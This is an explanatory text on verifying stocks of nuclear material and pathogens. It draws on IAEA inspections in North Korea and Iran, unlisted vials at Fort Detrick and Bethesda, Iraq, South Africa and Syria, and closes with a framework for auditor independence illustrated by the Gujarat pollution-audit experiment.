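Measuring 52 canisters a month would take a lot of work, most of it repeated from the previous month. Seals let inspectors avoid much of that repetition. After checking a canister, an inspector runs a wire through the lid and fastens the wire with a uniquely marked seal. At the next visit, if the seal is intact and matches the agency's record, she can carry over the earlier measurement.

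A seal on a canister helps inspectors detect whether someone has opened it. Anyone with wire cutters can remove the seal, but putting the same one back is hard. Inspectors also have to examine the container itself, since someone might cut through the bottom and leave the lid alone. An intact seal means only that the contents are probably the same as when the inspector applied it, even if the canister was full of sand, so inspectors have to measure the contents before sealing them.

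Cameras cover places where material has to pass, such as the door of a store or the pond where a reactor keeps its spent fuel. They can take pictures at intervals, as long as the interval is shorter than the time needed to move an item. If moving a heavy cask takes 40 minutes, a picture every 10 minutes should catch it. The agency puts its cameras in housings that reveal tampering, because the operator is alone with them most of the time. A power cut or a dead light bulb can still leave a gap in the pictures, so inspectors often use seals and cameras together.

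The result is continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that an item has not changed since the last check. Without that record, the material may well still be in its canisters, but inspectors have to measure it again before they can confirm that.

Environmental samples let inspectors look for traces of activity that took place when they were absent. An inspector wipes a wall, bench or equipment with a cloth, and a laboratory analyses the dust. Plants that handle uranium or plutonium leave tiny particles behind, even after a thorough cleaning. If a state says that a plant has only ever enriched uranium to 5%, a particle enriched to 60% needs explaining. The particle might have arrived on second-hand equipment, and one particle is poor evidence of how much material was produced. In North Korea, wiping surfaces gave inspectors some of their best evidence.

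### North Korea, 1992

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only on 10 April 1992. On 4 May it gave the agency its initial report on its nuclear material. According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright 1994), North Korea declared that it had separated about 100 grams of plutonium, too little for a bomb, from a few damaged fuel rods. It said it had done so in a single campaign in the spring of 1990, at a plant in Yongbyon that it called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

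Separating plutonium from spent fuel leaves highly radioactive liquid waste. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste, and wiped the insides of the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handle fresh plutonium. The plant's technicians were willing to help but had to improvise to reach some of the waste. North Korean officials later told the agency that this had exposed some of the technicians to too much radiation. The samples went to the agency's laboratory in Austria and to others in Europe and the United States.

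The laboratories could work out dates because plutonium from a reactor is a mixture of isotopes, versions of the element with slightly different masses. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into another element, americium-241, and half of it is gone after about 14 years. Chemical separation removes nearly all the americium, so the process starts again from close to zero. After t years the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is approximately:

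**2^(t/14.3) − 1**

That comes to about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea's account was true, residues sampled in the summer of 1992 should all have measured close to 10%. According to Albright, the analyses instead pointed to separate efforts in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

A sloppy separation can leave some americium in the plutonium, which makes it look older than it is. That might explain the 1989 date but not the 1991 date, because leftover americium never makes plutonium look younger.

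The longer a fuel rod stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Separated plutonium and traces in the waste should therefore have the same fraction of plutonium-240 if they came from the same rods. The fractions differed, which implied that the plant had processed other rods too. The agency also calculated that the fuel had been irradiated for longer than North Korea claimed, and therefore that the plant had separated more plutonium.

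North Korea answered some of this by saying that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had become mixed with the newer waste, and that the agency had misjudged how irradiation varied from rod to rod. Some American and IAEA officials thought these explanations could account for a few of the discrepancies, but neither explanation could account for the glove boxes.

The analysis was much better at showing that the declaration was wrong than at showing by how much. The inspectors had two theories about where the extra plutonium came from. If it came from a small research reactor, it amounted to a few tens of grams at most, but if it came from the larger reactor at Yongbyon, it could be several kilograms. Albright wrote, based on both intelligence and inspections, that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kg. He warned that such estimates could be too high because no one wanted to underestimate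 the amount.

The missing waste might have settled the matter. In September 1992 inspectors visited a building under military control that appeared to have one storey and no basement. American satellite photographs showed that it originally had two storeys, and that someone had since piled earth around the lower one. Earlier pictures showed trenches, perhaps for pipes, between the building and the Radiochemical Laboratory. The agency asked to go back and take samples from below the floor. It also asked to see a second suspected waste site nearby, which North Korea had covered with earth and landscaped.

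The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) records the refusals that followed. North Korea said the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear work, and objected to the agency's use of information from a third party. The agency replied that it couldn't ignore the pictures because its own samples had already cast doubt on the initial report. On 9 February 1993 it formally requested access to both sites. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, but it suspended the withdrawal in June, just before it was due to take effect.

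A year later the inspectors lost another source of evidence. In May 1994 North Korea began unloading the larger reactor without the measures the agency had asked for. The inspectors wanted to pick a few hundred rods from known positions in the core and test whether they had been there since 1986, as North Korea said. North Korea offered to let them take samples once the rods were in the storage pond. The agency refused because by then nobody could have told which part of the core a rod had come from. Without that information, the inspectors couldn't have reconstructed the reactor's history, even if all the fuel was in the pond.

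The inspectors took their own samples and sent them to laboratories that North Korea did not control. If they had only compared the declared 100 grams with the plutonium they were shown, they would probably have found little wrong.

### Iran, 2025–2026

Inspectors had measured most of Iran's stock before they lost the ability to check it. Before June 2025 they inspected almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Israel attacked several Iranian nuclear sites from 13 June, and the United States attacked three on 22 June. The agency stopped verification when the attacks began, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

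The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on the day the attacks started. That enrichment level is a short technical step from the 90% usual for weapons. The agency had verified 432.9 kg of this uranium, but not the other 8 kg. Its estimate also draws on information from Iran and on how the plants had run in the past. The 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

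Those figures describe June 2025. In the same report, the IAEA wrote that it could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium. It could no longer verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium, or how many centrifuges (the machines that enrich it) Iran had. Its knowledge of the centrifuges was incomplete even before June 2025, because since February 2021 it had been unable to visit the workshops that make them.

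Inspectors lost access in stages. In September 2025 Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran ended the agreement on 20 November. Even so, by late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except for a power plant still under construction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February stopped inspections again, and inspectors have since been able to work only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The fuel in its reactor is Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, according to Liechtenstein's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), so the only site they can check has none of the material that worries them most.

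For the rest, the agency has had to rely on commercial satellite images. They showed regular vehicle traffic near the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images can't show what the vehicles were carrying or whether the uranium is still in the tunnels.

The inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told the agency about in June 2025. They planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* quotes the agency as saying in November 2026 that it still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

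That admission came in a report dated 13 November 2026, in which the agency said it was "not able to conclude" that Iran had not diverted declared nuclear material. This is weaker than saying that Iran had diverted some. On 18 November the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told a press conference that the agency couldn't say where the material was or what had happened to it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي*, an Arabic news report. The next day the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Murphy's (2026) report from the Board's meeting in Vienna.

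Iran argues that normal inspections are impossible while it is under threat of attack. It told the agency in November that President Trump kept publicly threatening to strike its nuclear facilities. It has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for military strikes. Inspections do carry a risk here that the NUMEC auditors never had to consider. A state that accurately declares where it keeps its most sensitive material has also handed over a list of targets, even if the inspectors guard it well. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, suggested that the request to see the damaged sites was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked.

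The agency accepts that the attacks created an unprecedented situation but maintains that Iran can't suspend its agreement under any circumstances. Grossi has proposed returning step by step, without waiting for a wider political deal. On 17 June 2026 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum under which a final agreement would settle what happens to the enriched uranium, including by diluting it in Iran under the agency's supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, according to Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the November report.

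If the inspectors return, they will need a new declaration before they can check much. Iran's agreement requires it to file a special report on the location and condition of its material after an event such as an attack or an earthquake, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. The inspectors would then have to find the containers and measure them again, because no unbroken set of seals and pictures links today's stock to the 432.9 kg they once verified.

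Finding all 440.9 kg of the uranium would largely restore the accounts. If inspectors found only 400 kg, they would not know whether the missing 40.9 kg, almost one significant quantity, was under rubble, had been scattered by the bombing, or had been taken away. They would also have to ask whether Iran had enriched more uranium in the meantime, which the old inventory could not show.

### Inspectors' time and the state's consent

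The standard agreement limits routine inspection at each kind of plant, even in a cooperative state. For a plant that processes plutonium, the ceiling is 30 × √E person-days a year, where E is the plant's stock or annual throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. The imaginary plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year would get at most about 2,680 person-days, equivalent to about seven inspectors on site every day. The ceiling would only double for a plant four times as large.

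For a reactor or a sealed store, the allowance is a sixth of a person-year, or 50 days. The low figure makes sense if the seals and cameras work, because inspectors then mostly need to check those. Under Iran's agreement the agency must also keep its checks on less sensitive material to a minimum, as long as this doesn't hamper safeguards.

Money also limits the agency. Member states both pay for its inspections and host them, which gives them two reasons to prefer short ones. In the store with 200 small canisters, an agency that could afford only 14 checks would have to accept a 50% chance of missing a theft of 8 kg. The formula does not determine what risk is acceptable, so someone has to choose it, knowing how many inspectors there are.

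The agency needed North Korea's cooperation to enter the building at Yongbyon, so more inspectors wouldn't have got it in. North Korea's agreement allowed special inspections when the information from the state and from routine visits was inadequate. But under the article on extra locations, which the IAEA reproduced in its 1993 report, the agency may obtain access to them "in agreement with" North Korea. If the two sides disagree, the Board can declare the access essential and urgent and call on the state to grant it without delay. The Board did this in February 1993, and North Korea still refused.

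The agency cannot force its way into a site, so a refusal leads to a finding and a referral. On 1 April 1993 the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council. In September 2026 it reported Iran to the Council as well. In both cases other governments learned that the agency could no longer vouch for the state's declaration, which they would not have learned from the state's own accounts. As of 19 November 2026, however, the inspectors still had no access to the uranium at Isfahan.

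## Stock that was never recorded or never declared

The inspectors in the store of 200 canisters drew their sample from the operator's list, so they could not have picked a canister that wasn't on it. Seals and cameras have the same limitation, because inspectors can only use them on things and places they know about.

Looking for each listed item on the shelves tests whether inventory records are correct. Looking on the list for each item found on the shelves tests whether the records are complete, but only for the shelves that somebody searches. Completeness is the hardest claim to verify because neither check would find an unlisted box in a place that nobody searches.

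### Fort Detrick, 2009

In January 2009, a spot check at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, found 20 samples of Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus in a box that should have held 16. The commander, Colonel John Skvorak, then suspended research on "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that US laboratories must register because someone could use them as weapons. Laboratory officials had thought it was enough to find every item listed in their database, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research*. The Army wanted them to match every select agent in the building to the database.

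In a memo quoted in Scientific American's *Army anthrax lab suspends research to inventory its germs*, Skvorak rated the probability that more unlisted vials would turn up as "high". He blamed such vials on accounting errors, transcription errors and samples that nobody had taken over when an employee left.

Staff searched 335 freezers and refrigerators between 4 February and 27 May and found more than 9,200 vials that weren't in the records, according to CBS News' *9,200 Uncounted Vials Found At Army Lab*. Some contained the microbes that cause Ebola, plague and anthrax. Most of the vials came from researchers who had retired or left since 1943. The laboratory had catalogued about 70,000 items, so the unlisted vials added about 13%. None of the catalogued items was missing, so the laboratory's accounts had met its old standard.

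An unlisted vial is also easier to steal unnoticed, because its disappearance creates no discrepancy in the accounts. The Army had a particular reason to worry about this, because in 2008 the FBI had announced that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the laboratory, was solely responsible for the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before trial, and his lawyer maintained that he was innocent.

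The Army introduced spot checks at all five of its biological and chemical research centres. The four centres other than Fort Detrick reported no discrepancies, so the Army saw no need to search them fully. But the first four extra samples at Fort Detrick were found because they were in a listed box. If the checkers at the other centres also started from their lists, they could have missed any unlisted boxes.

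### Bethesda, 1972–2014

The 327 vials at Bethesda were in twelve cardboard boxes on a shelf in an unlocked cold room. The dates on their labels ranged from 1946 to 1964, and those on the six smallpox vials from 1947 to 1959. In 1972 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) transferred the division that used the building to the FDA, and neither agency seems to have recorded the vials.

Two later events called for a complete inventory, and the FDA concluded in its own review that it had not done one either time. The first was the eradication of smallpox in 1980, when the remaining virus was supposed to go to the two official laboratories. The second was the start of the federal registration scheme for select agents in 2003. A 2002 law had also required laboratories to report what they held, on a form that listed the smallpox virus by name, but neither the NIH nor the FDA reported any.

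The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) investigated the discovery with the FBI. According to CDC (2014), the cold room had no access logs and no inventory of its contents. At least two of the six smallpox vials still contained live virus.

The researcher who opened the boxes had worked in the room daily since 1992 and had noticed them that year, according to a 2016 memo by the majority staff of the House Energy and Commerce Committee. When the staff asked who the room's property custodian was, the FDA answered that the room had none because it contained no "accountable property", a term that covered computers and equipment worth more than $5,000.

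People had searched the campus for dangerous samples only two years earlier. In January 2012 two NIH researchers admitted having unregistered anthrax, and the NIH then found more in three other unregistered places. One was an FDA laboratory freezer in the same building as the smallpox. Lead researchers on the campus had to sign a form saying they had checked their laboratories and found no other select agents. The one who worked near the cold room told the House staff he had checked only his own materials. The forms therefore did not cover the boxes on the shelf, which had no owner.

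NIH safety inspectors had been in the cold room. In October 2011 one of them asked for all cardboard to be removed because it encourages mould. In 2012 the inspectors reported that the room contained no cardboard, although the twelve boxes were presumably still on the shelf. An NIH official later said that the inspectors had been concerned only about abandoned cardboard on floors or in wet piles. The House staff rejected that explanation, citing inspection records and interviews.

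After the discovery, both agencies searched everywhere, including places where they didn't expect to find anything. Neergaard (2014), in *Forgotten vials of ricin, smallpox and plague uncovered in NIH labs review*, reported that the NIH found a bottle of ricin, a powerful poison, in a forgotten box. The bottle was thought to be 85 to 100 years old. The NIH also found samples labelled as the causes of botulism, plague, tularemia and melioidosis. Most of these finds were in historical collections, in laboratories that weren't cleared to hold them. The cleared laboratories took regular inventories, so the NIH had been checking most carefully in the places where it already knew dangerous materials were kept.

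The FDA said that it now had a full account of hazardous agents at all its facilities. But the labels on the smallpox boxes skipped IID and IIE, and CDC and FBI investigators thought at least two boxes might be missing. Without an earlier inventory, nobody can establish what was in them or whether they were ever in that room.

### The Institut Pasteur, 2014

The Institut Pasteur in Paris had the opposite problem, because its records listed tubes that its staff couldn't find. During an annual inventory required by French rules, they discovered that 2,349 tubes were missing from a high-security laboratory, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. The tubes contained fragments of the SARS virus, taken from patients in the 2003 epidemic. Without the records, nobody would have known that the tubes were gone.

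The list didn't show where the missing samples had gone. The institute's director, Christian Bréchot, thought someone had probably destroyed them by mistake while moving samples after a freezer failed in 2012. He told Le Quotidien du Médecin that no tube left the laboratory without being sterilised. Outside experts concluded that the missing samples couldn't infect anyone. Researchers had repeatedly tried and failed to grow the virus from them, and they had been warm for several days after the freezer broke down. The institute still filed a criminal complaint against persons unknown, because it couldn't rule out malice.

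The institute reported the loss to the French medicines regulator, whose inspectors didn't find the tubes either. They did find "dysfunction" in how the laboratory tracked its material, according to Medical Xpress' *French lab shut after losing SARS virus samples* (2014), and the regulator ordered a new tube-by-tube inventory. In a confidential note reported by Le Quotidien du Médecin, two ministers complained that the authorities had learned of the loss two months late and that a list of people with access wasn't available at first.

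Bréchot's explanation is plausible, but a disposal record made at the time would have been much better evidence. The institute was also slow to fix its record-keeping. In February 2017, government inspectors were still asking it to draw up a traceability plan without delay (Knecht, d’Autume and colleagues, *Institut Pasteur*, 2017).

### Why a count of vials proves so little

Someone who steals a pathogen needs only enough living material to start a culture, whereas a plutonium thief needs kilograms. A bacterium that divides every 30 minutes can become about a trillion cells in 20 hours if the food lasts. Viruses take more work because they need living cells to grow in, but growing smallpox takes no rare equipment. Two of the Bethesda labels read "2nd egg passage", meaning that someone had grown the virus in eggs and then used that virus to infect more eggs.

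A technician who took a speck from one vial could grow more of the pathogen within days than he left behind, and the vial count would still match the list. A matching count is therefore very weak evidence that nobody else has the pathogen.

A wrong count is often harmless. Three vials of Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus went missing from Fort Detrick in 2008, and Army investigators concluded that researchers had probably used them up without recording it. The tubes in Paris were apparently harmless too. Inspectors can judge whether a discrepancy in plutonium matters by comparing it with the amount needed for a bomb, but there is no such threshold for a virus, because a small sample can be grown into more.

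Inventories that rely on labels can also be wrong. Around 2002 or 2003, an NIH laboratory registered some sealed envelopes of dangerous bacteria using only the writing on the outside. Staff registered them again after a flood in 2007, still without opening them. When someone opened them in 2008, for the first time since 1960, one envelope contained seven more vials than its label listed.

An inventory still helps a laboratory learn what it has, assign someone to look after it and notice when whole boxes disappear. But to prevent the theft of a tiny amount, the laboratory has to control who gets near the vials and what they do there. In October 2008 the Army began requiring interviews, personnel checks, medical evaluations and drug tests for people with access, according to the Federation of American Scientists. These checks assess whether an insider is trustworthy, but can't establish whether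 someone took a sample ten years ago.

### Iraq before 1991

The laboratories in these cases forgot or lost track of what they held, but a state can deliberately leave things off its list. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, to check the enriched uranium fuel for its research reactors. The agency correctly reported that none of the fuel had been diverted. But in other buildings at Tuwaitha, Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for a bomb, and Iraq was building an enrichment plant at Tarmiya that it had never declared.

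The inspectors had little chance of finding any of this, because their routine visits covered only declared material at agreed points in declared facilities. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed a reason and a specific location. Better measurements of the reactor fuel wouldn't have revealed a plant that used different uranium.

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare its weapons programmes and let inspectors go where they chose. Iraq at first denied having an enrichment programme. In June, inspectors acting on American intelligence tried to enter a military site near Fallujah. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots while trucks drove away with large pieces of equipment, which the inspectors photographed. The equipment came from machines that use magnets to separate uranium isotopes. Iraq admitted to the programme in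 early July.

Safeguards on the declared fuel were still useful. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq planned to extract the highly enriched uranium from that fuel and quickly make a bomb. It would have had to do this between inspections or openly break with the agency. The war interrupted the plan, and inspectors later accounted for the fuel. But routine inspections covered only the declared stock, and the undeclared programme was also dangerous.

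### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a second agreement that states can add to their existing one. The agency's Board approved the model text in May 1997. The protocol widens what the state must declare and where inspectors may go.

Under the original agreement, the state mainly reports nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. Under the protocol, it must also describe every building on a nuclear site, its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research (even when no nuclear material is involved), and workshops that make items such as centrifuge parts. This gives the agency more information to compare. If a country makes parts for 2,000 centrifuges but declares a plant with only 1,000, inspectors have a reason to ask where the others are.

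Inspectors can visit other buildings on a declared site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for an inspection. They can also ask to visit places outside declared sites to resolve a question or inconsistency, and they can take environmental samples. At Tuwaitha in the 1980s, these powers would have let them into the buildings next to the reactors. Tarmiya would have been harder to inspect, since the agency would first have needed some sign that it was worth visiting.

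The protocol also changes what the agency can conclude. For a state with only the original agreement, the agency normally concludes that declared material stayed in peaceful use. If the protocol is also in force and the agency has finished a broader evaluation, it can conclude that all the state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. The broader conclusion is a judgment based on many sources, because inspectors cannot visit every building in a country.

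States choose whether to accept the protocol, and those with something to hide have the most reason to refuse. A state can also stop applying it, as Iran did in February 2021, when the agency lost access to the country's centrifuge workshops. Even a state that follows the protocol can restrict access within a site to protect commercial or military secrets. The protocol makes hiding a programme harder and riskier, but it does not guarantee that a state's declaration is complete.

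### Iraq after 1991

In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of the missiles and the chemical and biological weapons it had failed to declare. It invited no inspectors and kept poor records. The following year it began admitting to some of the destruction, but it didn't admit to having made biological weapons until 1995. By then its statements had little credibility, even when they were true.

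Inspectors could reconstruct some of what had happened. The Soviet Union had supplied 819 Scud missiles, which gave them a starting figure that didn't depend on Iraq. Missiles also leave pieces that people can count. By examining wreckage, engine parts and records of missiles fired in war or training, the inspectors accounted for 817.

Anthrax was harder to verify. Iraq said it had poured its stock into the ground, and soil samples could show that anthrax had been there. But in March 2003 the chief UN weapons inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that even a measurement of the amount dumped would be open to interpretation. Inspectors would also need to establish how much Iraq had made. Even if they confirmed that a state had destroyed the 8,000 litres it claimed, the state could still have 2,000 left if it had made 10,000.

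The United States and Britain invaded later that month, having argued that Iraq still had such weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country afterwards, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991, and it found no evidence that Iraq had resumed production. American troops came across thousands of old chemical munitions over the following years, so Iraq's account was true of its active stockpile but not of every shell.

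Iraq had destroyed most of the evidence along with the weapons. If inspectors had watched, they could have counted the munitions, sampled the contents and sealed the remains. They would still have had to ask whether Iraq had brought everything, but they would have known what it destroyed. The missing tubes in Paris raised the same difficulty on a much smaller scale.

### South Africa

South Africa also dismantled its weapons without outside witnesses. It had built six nuclear bombs and was working on a seventh when it ended the programme. It took them apart, joined the NPT in July 1991 and declared its nuclear material to the IAEA, but didn't tell the public or the agency about the bombs until March 1993.

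Uranium from a dismantled bomb still exists, unlike anthrax poured into the ground, so inspectors could weigh and sample South Africa's. To check whether the country might have made more, they went through years of operating records from the enrichment plant, interviewed staff and visited former weapons sites, including the shafts dug in the Kalahari Desert for a nuclear test. South Africa promised access to any site inspectors reasonably asked to see.

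An enrichment plant doesn't create uranium-235, so what goes in must come out in either the product or the waste:

**uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste**

Natural uranium is about 0.711% uranium-235, so a hypothetical plant that processed 100 tonnes of it would have started with about 711 kg of uranium-235. If nearly all the uranium ended up as waste containing 0.45% uranium-235, the waste would hold almost 450 kg of uranium-235 and the product a little over 260 kg. If the state had declared only 100 kg of uranium-235 in the product, inspectors would have good reason to look for the rest.

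The calculation is sensitive to small errors. Misjudging the waste by 0.01 percentage points would shift the estimate by about 10 kg, or two-fifths of a significant quantity. The records also have to be genuine and cover the whole life of the plant. The IAEA concluded that South Africa's declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced, which strongly supports the declaration but doesn't prove it accurate to the kilogram.

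South Africa's cooperation was some evidence that it had no hidden stock, because a state with one would take a large risk by opening its old records and sites. But cooperation wouldn't have been enough without the records, because a willing government can still be unable to say what its predecessors made.

### Syria

Syria's new government is in roughly that position. Under President Bashar al-Assad, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American airstrikes. It declared 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Arab politics. The declared chemicals left the country in 2014 for destruction. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the convention, verified the dismantling of the declared production facilities.

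The OPCW had confirmed only the destruction of the chemical weapons Syria had declared, but some people on social media took this to mean that Syria had none left. Syria later acknowledged that its first declaration was incomplete and amended it repeatedly, but inspectors kept finding gaps and contradictions. By June 2025 they had raised 26 issues, of which 19 remained unresolved, according to Global Issues' *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile* (2025). Some of the unresolved issues concerned agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared.

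After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new authorities gave the inspectors access to sites, staff and documents, and the potential search area grew. In January 2026 Syria had 26 declared sites, but the OPCW had received information pointing to more than 100 others, according to Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026).

In May 2026 inspectors visited several undeclared locations in Syria that they considered a high priority. They found dozens of undeclared chemical weapons, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), as well as related materials and extensive documentation. The munitions included a type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

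The discovery confirmed the long-disputed claim that the Assad government had not declared everything, but it didn't establish that the new list was complete. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the Security Council in June that Syria still had to declare the weapons and destroy them under OPCW supervision, and that inspectors needed to visit more sites, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Syria's representative said his government had facilitated 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents.

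If an undeclared store is hidden at one of 100 suspected sites and inspectors visit 30 at random, they have a 30% chance of finding it. Good documents can improve those odds considerably by pointing inspectors to the right site. But if the store is at a site nobody suspects, inspectors won't find it even if they visit all 100.

### What outsiders caught and what they missed

Inspectors needed more than independence to find the smallpox vials. The NIH's safety inspectors didn't work for the FDA, and they missed the vials despite having been in the same room as the boxes. A CDC inspector working through the list of registered laboratories would have had no reason to enter the cold room. Anyone willing to open every box could have found the virus, and an FDA employee eventually did because his laboratory was moving.

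At Fort Detrick, insiders found the unlisted vials after the Army insisted on a different kind of inventory. At the Institut Pasteur, insiders noticed the loss, but outsiders helped judge the danger and make the institute check everything else. An outsider could probably have spotted the weaknesses earlier by examining how these laboratories kept their records, even without finding a missing or unlisted vial.

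Outsiders are better at finding unlisted stock when they have information that didn't come from the holder's list. In 2011 a CDC inspector preparing to visit an NIH laboratory in Montana noticed scientific papers suggesting that a researcher had worked with antibiotic-resistant plague. The researcher had received the bacteria in 2007 without approval, which neither the registration forms nor the routine inspections had revealed. The NIH retrained its researchers as a result, and during that training the two with the unregistered anthrax came forward.

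Information about unrecorded stock can't always be confirmed. In 1995 NIH safety officers received an anonymous tip that a senior official had once mentioned smallpox in the freezers at one of its laboratories. They couldn't substantiate the tip, and nobody knows whether it referred to the vials in the cold room.

In Iraq and Syria the concealment was deliberate. International inspectors missed Iraq's enrichment programme for years. In Syria they recognised early that the declaration was unreliable, but couldn't find the undeclared weapons while the government that had hidden them was in power. Inspectors gained the access they had lacked after Iraq's military defeat and Syria's change of government.

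Outside bodies' records can also have gaps. Until 2015 the CDC's reporting form for select agents covered thefts, losses and releases, but not the discovery of unregistered material. The 2014 annual report to Congress therefore did not count the smallpox vials as a loss.

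## What makes a verifier independent, and what insiders do better

A good verifier needs more than independence, as the smallpox vials in Bethesda showed. Independence is also a matter of degree. For example, a company may have no say in what its auditor writes but still be free to hire a different auditor next year.

### Five questions about a verifier

Independence is easier to judge as five separate questions, which an outsider can usually answer from a contract, a law or past reports:

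- Who appoints and pays the verifier? A holder that can replace a strict auditor may end up with a lenient one without ever asking for leniency.
- Who chooses what the verifier examines? If the operator of the store with 200 canisters picks the 52 to open, the ten empty ones will stay closed.
- Does the verifier take its own measurements? If it doesn't, it can only check whether the holder's figures agree with one another.
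- Who may publish the findings? Outsiders can't act on a report that the holder keeps to itself.
- What follows a bad finding? If nothing does, the holder has little reason to fix the problem.

A good answer to one question doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. A verifier might draw a random sample of canisters, weigh each one and find several empty, but achieve nothing because its contract lets the holder suppress the report.

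The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audited NUMEC for Congress under an earlier name, has a similar list for fields where rare events can do great harm. Its *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) gives five tests for an oversight body: independence, the ability to perform reviews, technical expertise, transparency and the authority to enforce rules. Expertise is on the list because an inspector can be independent of the holder and still not understand what she is inspecting.

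Four common arrangements give different answers to the five questions. The table shows what is typical when the holder is a company:

| | Line managers | Internal audit office | Auditor hired by the holder | Public inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and pays | Senior management | The company, with the board overseeing the office | The company, which can switch auditors | The state |
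| Who chooses what to examine | The managers themselves | The chief auditor, with the board's approval | Whoever writes the contract | The inspectorate, within the law |
| Own measurements | Yes, of their own work | Yes, if it gets access | If the fee covers them | Usually |
| Who may publish | Senior management | The board | Usually the company | The inspectorate, within secrecy rules |
| After a bad finding | Managers decide | The board can order a repair | The company can repair the fault or change auditors | Penalties or closure |

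If the state is the holder, its own inspectorate is more like an internal audit office.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The hired auditor is the most common kind of outside check, and there is good experimental evidence about what goes wrong with it. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year. Auditors must renew their certificates every two years, can't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and can lose their certificates for filing false reports.

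*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on this system, run with the regulator's help. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. Taking and analysing all the required samples at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably reporting readings they had never taken.

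The study covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. They also had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's. In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, so that the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

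The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at some of these plants without warning the auditors. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors had reported 7% of readings as above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59%. The auditors had also put 73% of their readings in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Invented figures would explain that pattern, since a reading just under the limit attracts little attention.

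Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the factories overstated the share of readings within the limits by 29 percentage points, while assigned auditors overstated it by about 5. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the new system probably didn't just attract more honest firms.

Plants with assigned auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because more truthful reports mattered most to the plants that the regulator was most likely to punish. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the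 limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit.

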